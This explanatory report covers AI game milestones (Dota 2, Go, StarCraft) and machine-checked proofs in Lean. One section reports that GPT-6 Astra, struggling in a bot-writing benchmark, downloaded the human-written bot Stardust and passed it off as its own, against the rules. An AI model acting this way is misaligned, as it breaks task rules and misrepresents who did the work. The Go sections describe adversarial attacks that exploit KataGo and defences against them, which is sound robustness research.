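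The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows 6,188 teams of five instead of about 168 million. The match also left out several items that let a player control more than one unit at once. Fixed scripts decided which items the program's heroes bought and in what order they acquired abilities. The program received data from the game's software instead of watching the screen, so it got all at once information that a human has to click around to find. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than a typical human's, which is about 250.

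Berner and colleagues doubted that these differences in how the program received information about the game gave it a significant advantage, but they did not test this in matches. The limits on heroes and items probably matter more to the claim, because much of the skill in Dota 2 is in handling unfamiliar combinations. OpenAI Five beat the champions at a large part of the game, but we can't tell from this result who would have won the full game.

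A 2–0 score is also weak evidence, since a team would beat an equal opponent 2–0 a quarter of the time. OpenAI therefore let the public play the program for four days, partly to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but its win rate without those is still 99.0%.

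OpenAI's program played two games against OG, the best team, and thousands against whoever turned up, few of whom can have been as good. The thousands of games show that the program was very reliable against those players, but neither set gives a precise win rate against the best.

### Shin Jin-seo and the two-stone handicap

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more of it than the other. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a free program widely regarded as the strongest in the world. He lost the first game and won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

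Nobody doubted that the program was stronger, and Shin said beforehand that beating such a program on even terms was impossible. The handicap match measured the gap between them, which we can define as the number of stones at which each side would win half the games. Shin told Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that three stones would have given him the advantage. According to The Korea Times, some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six.

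Three games give only a rough measure of the gap. If two stones had made the sides exactly equal, Shin would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two games. The result is compatible with Shin having a win rate anywhere from 9% to 99% at that handicap. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* adds that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. The gap was therefore probably somewhat more than two stones, and Shin said after winning that he could not be confident of winning consistently.

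The handicap was worth about 18 points, and the software used in the broadcasts put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start. If that had been his real chance in each game, his chance of losing at least one of the three games would have been only 3%. The 99% was presumably the chance that a program would win from his position, so a machine's forecast is a poor substitute for results.

The measurement also depends on the time limits. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). With more time, KataGo might have won while giving a larger handicap.

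Anyone can download KataGo, so Shin could study it for months, which Kasparov could not do with Deep Blue. His preparation did not help him much in the first game, because an unusual second move by KataGo, which Shin thought had lost it about a point, made a month of his work useless. In the second game, Shin steered play into a known sequence of more than 50 moves. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, this settled a quarter of the board early and left less room for complications. A player who adapts like this does not have the same chance of winning every game, so the usual statistics for short matches are only approximate.

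### Searching for a weakness

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo differently, by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, under the normal rules of Go, and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's neural network to find out what KataGo would play next, but it could not look inside the network.

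The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple fix stopped it completely. The second used a *cyclic* attack, in which it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo but was not a practical defence.

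The adversary was otherwise a terrible player, and human amateurs beat it. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies an Elo lead of more than 600 points, yet KataGo is far stronger than the human champions, who are far stronger than the amateurs. Giving each player a single rating therefore can't account for all of these results.

One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. By contrast, Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap in his favour to compete with KataGo in ordinary play. The bot did not have the defences that KataGo's developers added later, so the expert and Shin did not face the same opponent.

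As far as Wang and colleagues knew, people had used KataGo since 2019 without finding this weakness, so four days of public games are weak evidence that OpenAI Five had no similar weakness. Human opponents mostly try strategies that make sense against other humans, while an adversary trained against a particular program can find a strategy that works only against that program.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

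In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary had stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved network, and the retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own approach, after much more of the same training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that used a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type judged groups of stones too locally. The table shows how well new attacks worked against each defence.

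| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
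| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but each one failed against at least one new attack. Win rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches, and the attack that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Some attackers needed only about 5% of the computing power used to train their opponent. Most of the attackers found another version of the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid.

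The result depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender trains last. KataGo could learn to beat any fixed attack with fairly little compute, but a new attacker could then train against the improved version. A developer who reports that a program beats all known attacks has therefore tested it only against attackers that had no chance to adapt to it. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not measure how vulnerable KataGo is today.

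### Two meanings of "superhuman"

A program's *average-case* strength is its expected score against some mixture of opponents. If opponents use strategy i with frequency wᵢ, and the program beats that strategy with probability pᵢ, its average win rate is the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ. Its *worst-case* strength is the smallest pᵢ, its lowest win rate against any one strategy. The early 2023 results show that KataGo could be nearly unbeatable on average and still have a worst-case win rate of at most 2.7% at 4,096 visits.

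The argument for the average-case reading is that it describes what happens in ordinary matches and that people judge each other by it. Nobody requires a human champion to beat an opponent who has played vast numbers of practice games against a frozen copy of the champion's brain. If that experiment were possible, it might find blind spots in people too. A person who fell for the ring once would also learn from it, but the version of KataGo under attack could not change between games.

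However, this unfair advantage was needed only to discover the attack. A person could then use it without access to the network, and other people beat several other top Go programs in the same way. Amateurs avoid the error, so it is hard to dismiss as a limit that all players share.

The two measures are also connected, because the average depends on what opponents know. Suppose a program wins 99% of games against ordinary play and 3% against the ring. If one opponent in 100 uses the ring, the program's average win rate is 98%. If half of them do, it falls to 51%. Publishing an attack can therefore turn a program that beats the best players into one that wins only about half its games against them, without any change to the program.

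The match results support calling KataGo superhuman if that means it beats every champion in normal play, and Shin's need for a handicap confirms that this was still true in 2026. The attacks refute the stronger claim that no human could reliably beat it, at least for the undefended versions. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also reproduce attacks on the defended programs, though the win rates in the table come from computer adversaries.

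The stronger claim is much harder to establish, because one successful attack disproves it, while a failed search for attacks doesn't prove that none exist. The 2016 StarCraft milestone requires only the weaker kind of superiority, since a program has to win just half its games against the best players. But the milestone doesn't specify whether those players may study the program first, which could decide who wins.

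## Has an AI beaten the best StarCraft players?

AI programs have beaten professional StarCraft II players, but there is no good evidence that any program has met the 2016 milestone, which requires beating the best players at least half the time while playing from a video of the screen. AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed in 2018 and 2019, came closest. It won its first ten games against professionals, but people disagreed about whether it won through better strategy or just faster clicking.

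### How the game works

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources. The players spend these on more workers, new buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players don't take turns, so one player's army can keep moving while the other player thinks. A typical game lasts about ten minutes.

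Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. They also see only one part of the map in detail at a time, through a movable view called the *camera*. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Most professionals specialise in one.

Players distinguish between *macro*, which is running the economy and planning the war, and *micro*, which is controlling individual units in a fight. When two equal groups of ten soldiers meet, a player who has all ten shoot at the same enemy, and pulls back each soldier that is nearly dead, can win with most of the army intact. This takes many fast, precise clicks. Speed is usually measured in *actions per minute* (APM), and professionals average several hundred.

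Computers are good at micro, the moment-to-moment control of individual units. Simple programs could do this with dozens of units long before any program could beat a good player. An AI might therefore win games through inhuman control despite mediocre plans, and those wins would be weak evidence of strategic ability.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. Many versions of it then played each other in a league for 14 days, and each could gain up to 200 years of playing experience. In December 2018, it played five games against each of two professionals from the same team, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results in January and called it the first AI to defeat a top professional player.

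The conditions were narrow, with all ten games on one map and both sides playing Protoss. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was using an unfamiliar race. MaNa specialises in Protoss and was a stronger opponent. He seems to have finished 13th in the main 2018 championship circuit, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The AI's five straight wins against him are barely compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%.

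*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) explains that TLO and MaNa also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game. A human who loses to an odd strategy can usually prepare for it in the next game, but this helps less when the opponent changes every time.

The game's software sent AlphaStar a list of units and buildings, with their positions, health and other properties, rather than an image of the screen. The list covered the whole map at once, except for the areas that the game hides from both humans and machines. AlphaStar gave orders directly through the software, so it could not misclick or press the wrong key.

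DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera and could see details only within the camera's view. It lost to MaNa in a live game on the day of the announcement. MaNa kept threatening the program's base with units from a flying transport, and the program never found a sensible response.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The camera may have made the game much harder for AlphaStar. The version that lost had trained for only seven days, which may have been too little. In the league, versions with that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa. Or AlphaStar may always have had weaknesses that a good player could find within a few games. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most but does not rule out the third.

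We can't tell from one game which of these explanations is right. DeepMind pointed out that the camera version had an internal rating of over 7,000, almost as high as that of a version without the restriction. But that rating came from games against other versions of AlphaStar. If none of them used MaNa's tactic, the rating didn't measure whether the program could defend against it.

### What average APM hides

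DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

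Many actions by human players achieve nothing. Korzekwa tested this by playing twice against the game's built-in AI, once normally and once with many pointless clicks. The extra clicks raised the average from 50 to 130 actions per minute (APM), but the two games went about equally well. In one 600-APM burst by Serral, the top player at the time, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key to produce new units.

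To find out how fast people play when precision matters, Korzekwa examined five-second bursts in AlphaStar's games against MaNa and in 15 games between human professionals.

| Measure | AlphaStar | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM, second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 495 APM | 615 APM (MaNa) |
| What the player was doing at the time | Winning a decisive fight | Switching back and forth between workers and a building |
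| Typical peak during fights | Over 400 APM in 14 bursts, over 500 in six of them | 200 to 350 APM, with none clearly above 450 |
| Lowest fighting peak that Korzekwa found for a winner | Just under 500 APM | 215 APM |

AlphaStar had the lower average and overall peak in actions per minute (APM), but it was much faster in fights. It also made no stray clicks, so 500 APM from AlphaStar achieved more than 500 from a person. Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to substantially affect the match against MaNa, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

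Korzekwa's measurements are rough because he is not an expert player and had to judge which actions belonged to a fight, and the software for reading the recordings was sometimes off by a few seconds. But the difference in fighting speed is large, and DeepMind's clarification also suggests that its AI acted faster in bursts. The averages therefore don't support DeepMind's claim that speed was not the reason for the wins.

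Speed can't fully explain AlphaStar's wins either. Earlier StarCraft programs could execute tens of thousands of actions per minute, and some could see the entire map at once. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. AlphaStar must have played much better than those programs in other ways, even if its plans alone would not have beaten MaNa.

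### The online games

In July 2019, DeepMind began testing new versions of AlphaStar on the European server run by Blizzard, the game's maker. Blizzard matches players of similar strength there. AlphaStar played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know which games would be against a machine.

The new version could play all three races. DeepMind also added programs called *exploiters* to its training league to find weaknesses in the main programs, which then learned to defend against the exploiters. This resembles the later attacks on the Go program KataGo, except that DeepMind used the attackers during training. The final programs had trained for 44 days.

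AlphaStar's Protoss, Terran and Zerg agents earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. Each reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, and Vinyals and colleagues placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the server. About 180 players could still have ranked above it, and the figure doesn't cover other servers, including South Korea's, where many top professionals play.

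The ratings allow a more direct comparison. Vinyals and colleagues approximate the chance that a player rated r beats one rated s as

P = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ converts the rating difference into a probability, using the normal distribution. They calculated a rating for TLO from 200 recent games and got 6,334, close to the official 6,336. By the formula, the Protoss version would win about 46% of its games against an opponent with TLO's official rating, the Terran version 31% and the Zerg version 19%. Against an opponent rated 7,000, the Protoss version would win about 10%.

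These estimates are uncertain because each final version played only 30 games. Even if every opponent had been equally strong, the case that gives the most precise estimate, the standard error of the rating would be about 130 points. Thirty games are too few to show whether the Protoss version was stronger or weaker than TLO, but the results give no reason to think it was as good as a world champion.

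Blind testing kept players from treating AlphaStar differently because it was a machine, but also from preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well the program would cope with opponents who played it repeatedly. They stopped an earlier round after 50 games because players had begun to identify the accounts.

Some opponents recognised the program from recordings. It never used control groups, the shortcuts that skilled players use to select several units at once. Korzekwa found that it sometimes trapped its units inside its own base or kept following a plan that was clearly failing. Strong players rarely make such mistakes, so the champions might have learned to provoke these errors.

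Serral reportedly played a few informal games against AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019 and lost most of them. DeepMind had published its results a few days earlier, so they don't include these games, and it is unclear which limits AlphaStar played under. If the reports are right, this was probably AlphaStar's most impressive result, but so few games cannot establish a win rate.

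### The new limits

DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) explains how it restricted the program for the online games. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A single such action could select units, give them an order and choose a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore allowed up to

22 × 3 × (60 / 5) = 792 APM

in a short burst. This was high enough to permit the 500-APM bursts from the games against MaNa. In practice, AlphaStar seems to have slowed down considerably. Korzekwa looked at some of the online games and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in fights. The data from Vinyals and colleagues include faster moments, but AlphaStar's averages and extremes were below those of human players for all three races. Human totals still contain more wasted actions, so this does not prove that AlphaStar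 was slower at useful ones.

AlphaStar also had to move a camera, and each move counted towards its action limit. Its orders took about 110 milliseconds to reach the game. The program set in advance when it would next look at the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to detect something unexpected.

The program kept some advantages. It could select any set of its units across the map, and its input listed facts that a person has to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. But its aim within the camera view was less precise than a person's. TLO, who helped DeepMind choose the limits and co-wrote the paper, said that the program's control was excellent but not superhuman and that playing against it felt fair. His approval was not independent, but it fits what Korzekwa saw in the recordings.

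The online games are therefore a much better test of strategy than the ten games of 2018. AlphaStar's results were less impressive there. But the opponents, races and maps had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the limits.

### Where should the limits stop?

Critics wanted DeepMind to remove AlphaStar's unfair advantages, but it is hard to say which advantages are unfair. A program limited to human speed still clicks more accurately than a person, so we could add random errors to its aim. It never gets tired or nervous, so we could make it play worse late in a match. It has also practised for longer than any human lifetime, and we could limit that too. But if we removed every difference, the program would be equivalent to a human player and should win about as often as one.

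This is a good reply to anyone who demands a match on completely equal terms. Vinyals and colleagues similarly write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers. They chose their limits by consulting professionals and Blizzard.

Even without a natural stopping point, some limits are less arbitrary than others, because we can choose them according to what we want to learn. A speed limit is unnecessary if the question is whether a program can win by any means. Someone interested in strategy, as Korzekwa is, should limit speed and precision but can allow the long training, because that is how the program learned its strategies.

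Human results can also help set a program's speed limit. Korzekwa found a professional who won a tournament game without exceeding 215 actions per minute (APM) in a fight, so that limit would not make the game unwinnable. If a program with that limit beat the best players, few people would attribute its wins to speed. The figure might need some adjustment, because Korzekwa could have missed a faster burst in the same game.

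In a small training experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar became weaker when they lowered the limit on how fast it could act, but also when they raised it. They suggest that the faster versions spent their training perfecting micro instead of learning varied strategies. We therefore can't estimate how much a program owes to its speed just by slowing it down after training, because a version trained under the lower limit might have learned a different way to win.

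### AlphaStar and the 2016 wording

The final wording of the 2016 milestone has no speed limit, so most of the dispute about actions per minute is irrelevant to whether AlphaStar met it, and the other conditions matter more.

| Condition | The games against TLO and MaNa | The online games | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game is StarCraft 2 | One race and one map | All three races and four maps | Met, most clearly online |
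| The opponents are the best human players | One professional using an unfamiliar race and one strong specialist | Opponents that the server chose, up to Grandmaster level | Not met |
| The program wins at least half its games | 10 out of 11 | Ratings suggest less than half against the best players | Not shown |
| The program works from a video of the screen | A list of units across the map | A list of units, with details limited to a camera view | Not met |

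The last row is decisive because AlphaStar never received video in any of these games. In its October announcement, DeepMind described the program as viewing the world through a camera, which is easy to misunderstand. The camera limited which entries on the list had full details, but the program did not have to recognise anything in an image. A person or program watching the screen has to tell apart dozens of overlapping units during a fight.

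If we drop the video condition and accept the reports about Serral, we can reasonably say that AlphaStar has beaten one of the best players. But the milestone refers to "the best human players", plural, and nobody has published a series of games against several champions under stated conditions. The milestone is therefore met only if we interpret the requirements for both opponents and input loosely.

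In AI Impacts' 2020 account, Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar's win over MaNa does not show that it was the stronger player in general, only that it was at "a broadly high professional level". But the same page makes a stronger claim by listing 2018 as the end of the period from beginner to superhuman play. One forecaster has since reversed a published verdict on this milestone.

No later system is known to have met the milestone's full wording by December 2026. Other teams have built programs that play the whole game, such as TStarBot-X and StarCraft Commander, but neither of these is known to have beaten the best players from video.

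However, the survey asked only when the task would be feasible, and in 2019 Korzekwa had the impression from machine-learning experts that adding video was not out of reach. Twenty people, mostly friends and colleagues, gave a median forecast of two years for a harder version, in which the program would play from the screen at human speed and clearly surpass the best players. Nobody seems to have demonstrated such a program by 2021 or since, possibly for lack of interest. The task is probably feasible by now, given how much AI has improved, but this is a guess.

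### Language models in 2026

AlphaStar was a specialised program that learned from nearly a million human games. Researchers now test general-purpose language models on StarCraft, usually without training them for the game.

Language models that control the game directly are still poor players. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play 171 matches of *StarCraft: Brood War*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at a high reasoning setting, but it faced only other models. Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. The models often sent soldiers into battle one at a time, and a Grok model issued only six batches of commands in a 43-minute game.

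Models now act too slowly, rather than too fast as AlphaStar did. Astra averaged 12.6 actions per minute in its 18 wins, while AlphaStar averaged 277 against the professionals. The game continues while a model reasons, so the model can lose its base before it decides how to defend it.

One solution is to separate planning from action. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to set goals about once a minute, such as saving for a second base. A faster model then chose each action from a list, typically in less than half a second, and ordinary code carried it out. The system won all four of its StarCraft II games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest. It lost its only game against one with a vision advantage. An earlier version of the fast model's controller, playing without Astra's plans, had failed to beat a much weaker opponent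 within 20 minutes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*. They added a model to their program that predicts what the player will soon observe, which raised its win rate by 15 to 30 percentage points against three levels of the game's built-in AI.

A language model can also write a program before the game and let the program play alone. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave models a description of StarCraft II, access to its raw interface and an empty file. Astra had three separate sessions for each level of opponent. Its programs won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games against Elite, the strongest built-in AI that doesn't cheat, and 16, 5 and 12 of 16 against the strongest one that does. Programs by Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 won no games at that higher level.

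These programs can react as fast as their code runs because they don't consult the language model during play. But a program written to beat one opponent may lose to another. The programs Astra wrote to beat the Elite AI won at most one game in six against the strongest cheating AI, while its best program for that stronger opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels.

Beating the built-in AI is also little evidence that a system could beat champions. DeepMind put the Elite AI at around the level of a human in the Gold league, far below Grandmaster. An early version of AlphaStar, trained only to imitate people, won 96% of its Protoss games against Elite, but its online Protoss rating was 3,607, almost 2,700 points below the final version's. None of the results with language models is close to meeting the 2016 milestone.

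### StarSkirmish and the copied player

StarSkirmish tests whether language models can write programs, called *bots*, that play StarCraft well. It uses Brood War, for which hobbyists have been writing bots for many years. McPheeters published the first version in September 2026 (*StarSkirmish Bench*). Each model had an hour to write a Protoss bot, and could play practice games and study what went wrong. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for the best score among the models, but the leading human-written bot, Stardust, was stronger.

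A longer experiment called Hillclimb removed the one-hour limit. According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* (2026), Astra and Claude had to improve their bots and climb through five tiers of opponents, with Stardust in the top tier. On 2 October, while struggling against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto, Astra downloaded Stardust and began using it in place of its own bot.

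Copying an existing bot broke the experiment's rules. Models could practise against established bots but not read their source code, Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*. Stardust's author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen, also forbids people to enter modified copies of it in StarCraft AI competitions without written permission. An earlier bot of his had led to many near-copies in 2018.

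McPheeters restored Astra's code to a version from before the download. A few hours later, he said that Astra's own bot could beat top-tier bots, according to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze* (2026). That is a better sign of Astra's ability than any win with Stardust would have been, though the report gives no win rate.

The gap remained large under the one-hour limit in the next version of the benchmark, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026). Astra scored highest of the nine models, but its bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. McPheeters had turned off the models' web tools, so they could not download a rival bot this time.

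If Astra had won a game with Stardust, the scoreboard would have recorded a win for Astra, but Nielsen's code would have made every decision in the game. Astra would have contributed only the choice of which bot to copy, so the win would have demonstrated Nielsen's skill at programming or strategy, not Astra's.

The bots that Astra wrote itself are a less clear case, but it seems fair to credit Astra with them and their wins, because it wrote their strategy and improved it through practice. Astra didn't play those games either, since the bots ran without it. It also started from a simple working bot and had human-written software for analysing maps and simulating fights. AlphaStar's wins also depended on human work, because it began by imitating people's games, but it did not simply run another player's program.

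The 2016 StarCraft milestone leaves open how much human help a system may have. If someone wrote a bot that could beat the champions playing from video, an AI that downloaded the bot would arguably meet the milestone as worded. The theorem milestone avoids this problem by requiring the system to work autonomously.

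## How do we know that a machine's proof is correct?

The theorem milestone counts only correct proofs. Experts can check a proof by reading it, or someone can write it as a *formal proof*, in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. For a very long proof, the computer is more reliable. But it confirms only the exact statement in the code, so people still have to check that this statement is the theorem they have in mind.

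### Checking by reading

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, specialists called referees read it and judge whether the argument holds. They concentrate on the steps that look risky, rarely verify every line, and rely on earlier theorems without proving them again. Some mistakes get through, but later readers usually find them if the result matters.

People can check a proof only if they can read it. According to the *four-colour theorem*, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They argued that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. Their programs then ran for more than 1,000 hours to show that no such map could contain any of them.

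Nobody could repeat that calculation by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment with a machine, and that this changed the meaning of "proof". Defenders answered that people make more mistakes than computers in long calculations. The best-known error readers found in the next few years was indeed in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

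The *Robbins conjecture* caused much less dispute. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them let one add terms in any order, and the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + stands for "or" and n for "not". In October 1996 EQP, an automated prover by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, showed that they are, after searching for about eight days. EQP found the argument itself, whereas Appel and Haken's programs had worked through cases that people had prepared. But its proof was a short chain of equations, which anyone with enough patience could check by substitution. So the main trouble with the four-colour proof was its length, and some AI proofs are far longer.

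### How Lean works

A Lean project contains definitions, statements of theorems, and proofs. Here is a complete example, which proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨i + j, by omega⟩
```

The top line defines a number n as even if there is some whole number k with n = 2k. The statement below it means that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The last three lines are the proof. Since a and b are even, a = 2i for some i and b = 2j for some j. The proof then uses i + j as the number whose double is a + b. The word "omega" calls a procedure that does the remaining arithmetic, 2i + 2j = 2(i + j). If we replaced i + j with i + j + 1, Lean would report an error.

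Procedures like omega are complicated programs and may have bugs. But omega has to produce a full argument in elementary logical steps, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks each step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and consider it a natural fit for AI. The kernel rejects a false step whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

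The kernel itself could be faulty, and Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have therefore written other kernels in several languages, because two independent programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Anyone can submit a kernel to a public collection. Lean (2026) explains that when two kernels give different results for the same proof, the difference exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone.

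Until recently, the main obstacle to formal proof was the labour of writing it. The *de Bruijn factor* is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. In September 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that he suspected this factor was very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people had formalised few theorems there. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove one piece at a time. AI systems can now write formal proofs themselves. Two months after Fortnow's post, a startup published a Lean proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science.

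### What people still have to check

A file that passes the kernel can still fail to prove the intended theorem, most simply because it makes an extra assumption. Ordinary Lean proofs use three standard *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof, but a user can add others, including the theorem itself. A user can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will process the file with only a warning. These gaps are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes "sorry".

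Faulty definitions are harder to spot. If somebody mistyped the definition above as "n = k" instead of "n = 2 * k", every number would count as even, yet Lean would still accept the theorem with exactly the same proof. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. For the whole numbers in the example, 2 − 3 equals 0 because the type has no negative numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0.

González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced on a forum a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user quoted a line of the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Anything proved about a placeholder need not hold for the real function, so the absence of "sorry" was little reassurance.

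Even when the definitions are sound, the formal statement may not express the intended theorem. No kernel can check this match, called *statement fidelity*, because the intended theorem exists only in people's heads and papers.

### An accidentally easier problem

Problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns sums of powers. We choose different whole numbers d, all at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once?

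In late 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved the problem alone and checked the solution in Lean. But it had solved a weaker version, according to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website for Erdős's problems, found the solution fairly short and easy.

The difference between the versions is whether 1 counts as a power. Since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1, the weaker version provides three 1s. The available powers in order are then

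1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

We can make every whole number if each number in such a list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. To check this condition for any number x in the list, we first add up the powers of d that are smaller than x. By the usual formula for 1 + d + d² + …, their sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so adding these sums over all the values of d gives at least x − 1, as the condition requires.

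Without the 1s, the sum is smaller by 3. The argument then guarantees only x − 4, which is too little, so the problem needs different ideas. Mathematicians had failed to solve this harder version, although Erdős's wordings leave some doubt about which version he meant. In English the two questions look almost the same. Lean correctly confirmed a proof of the easier version, but somebody who knew the history had to explain why this was less of an achievement than it seemed.

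The best protection is to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Reviewers can then focus on a few lines of code, and a program can check the proof. One such program, SafeVerify, takes two compiled files and checks whether the second proves the theorems stated in the first, according to its entry in Lean's package directory. Mathematicians can also test a formal statement by deriving known consequences from it. If one of these is false, or the statement is suspiciously easy to prove, something is probably wrong.

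### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a simple estimate. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these inputs, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of ½.

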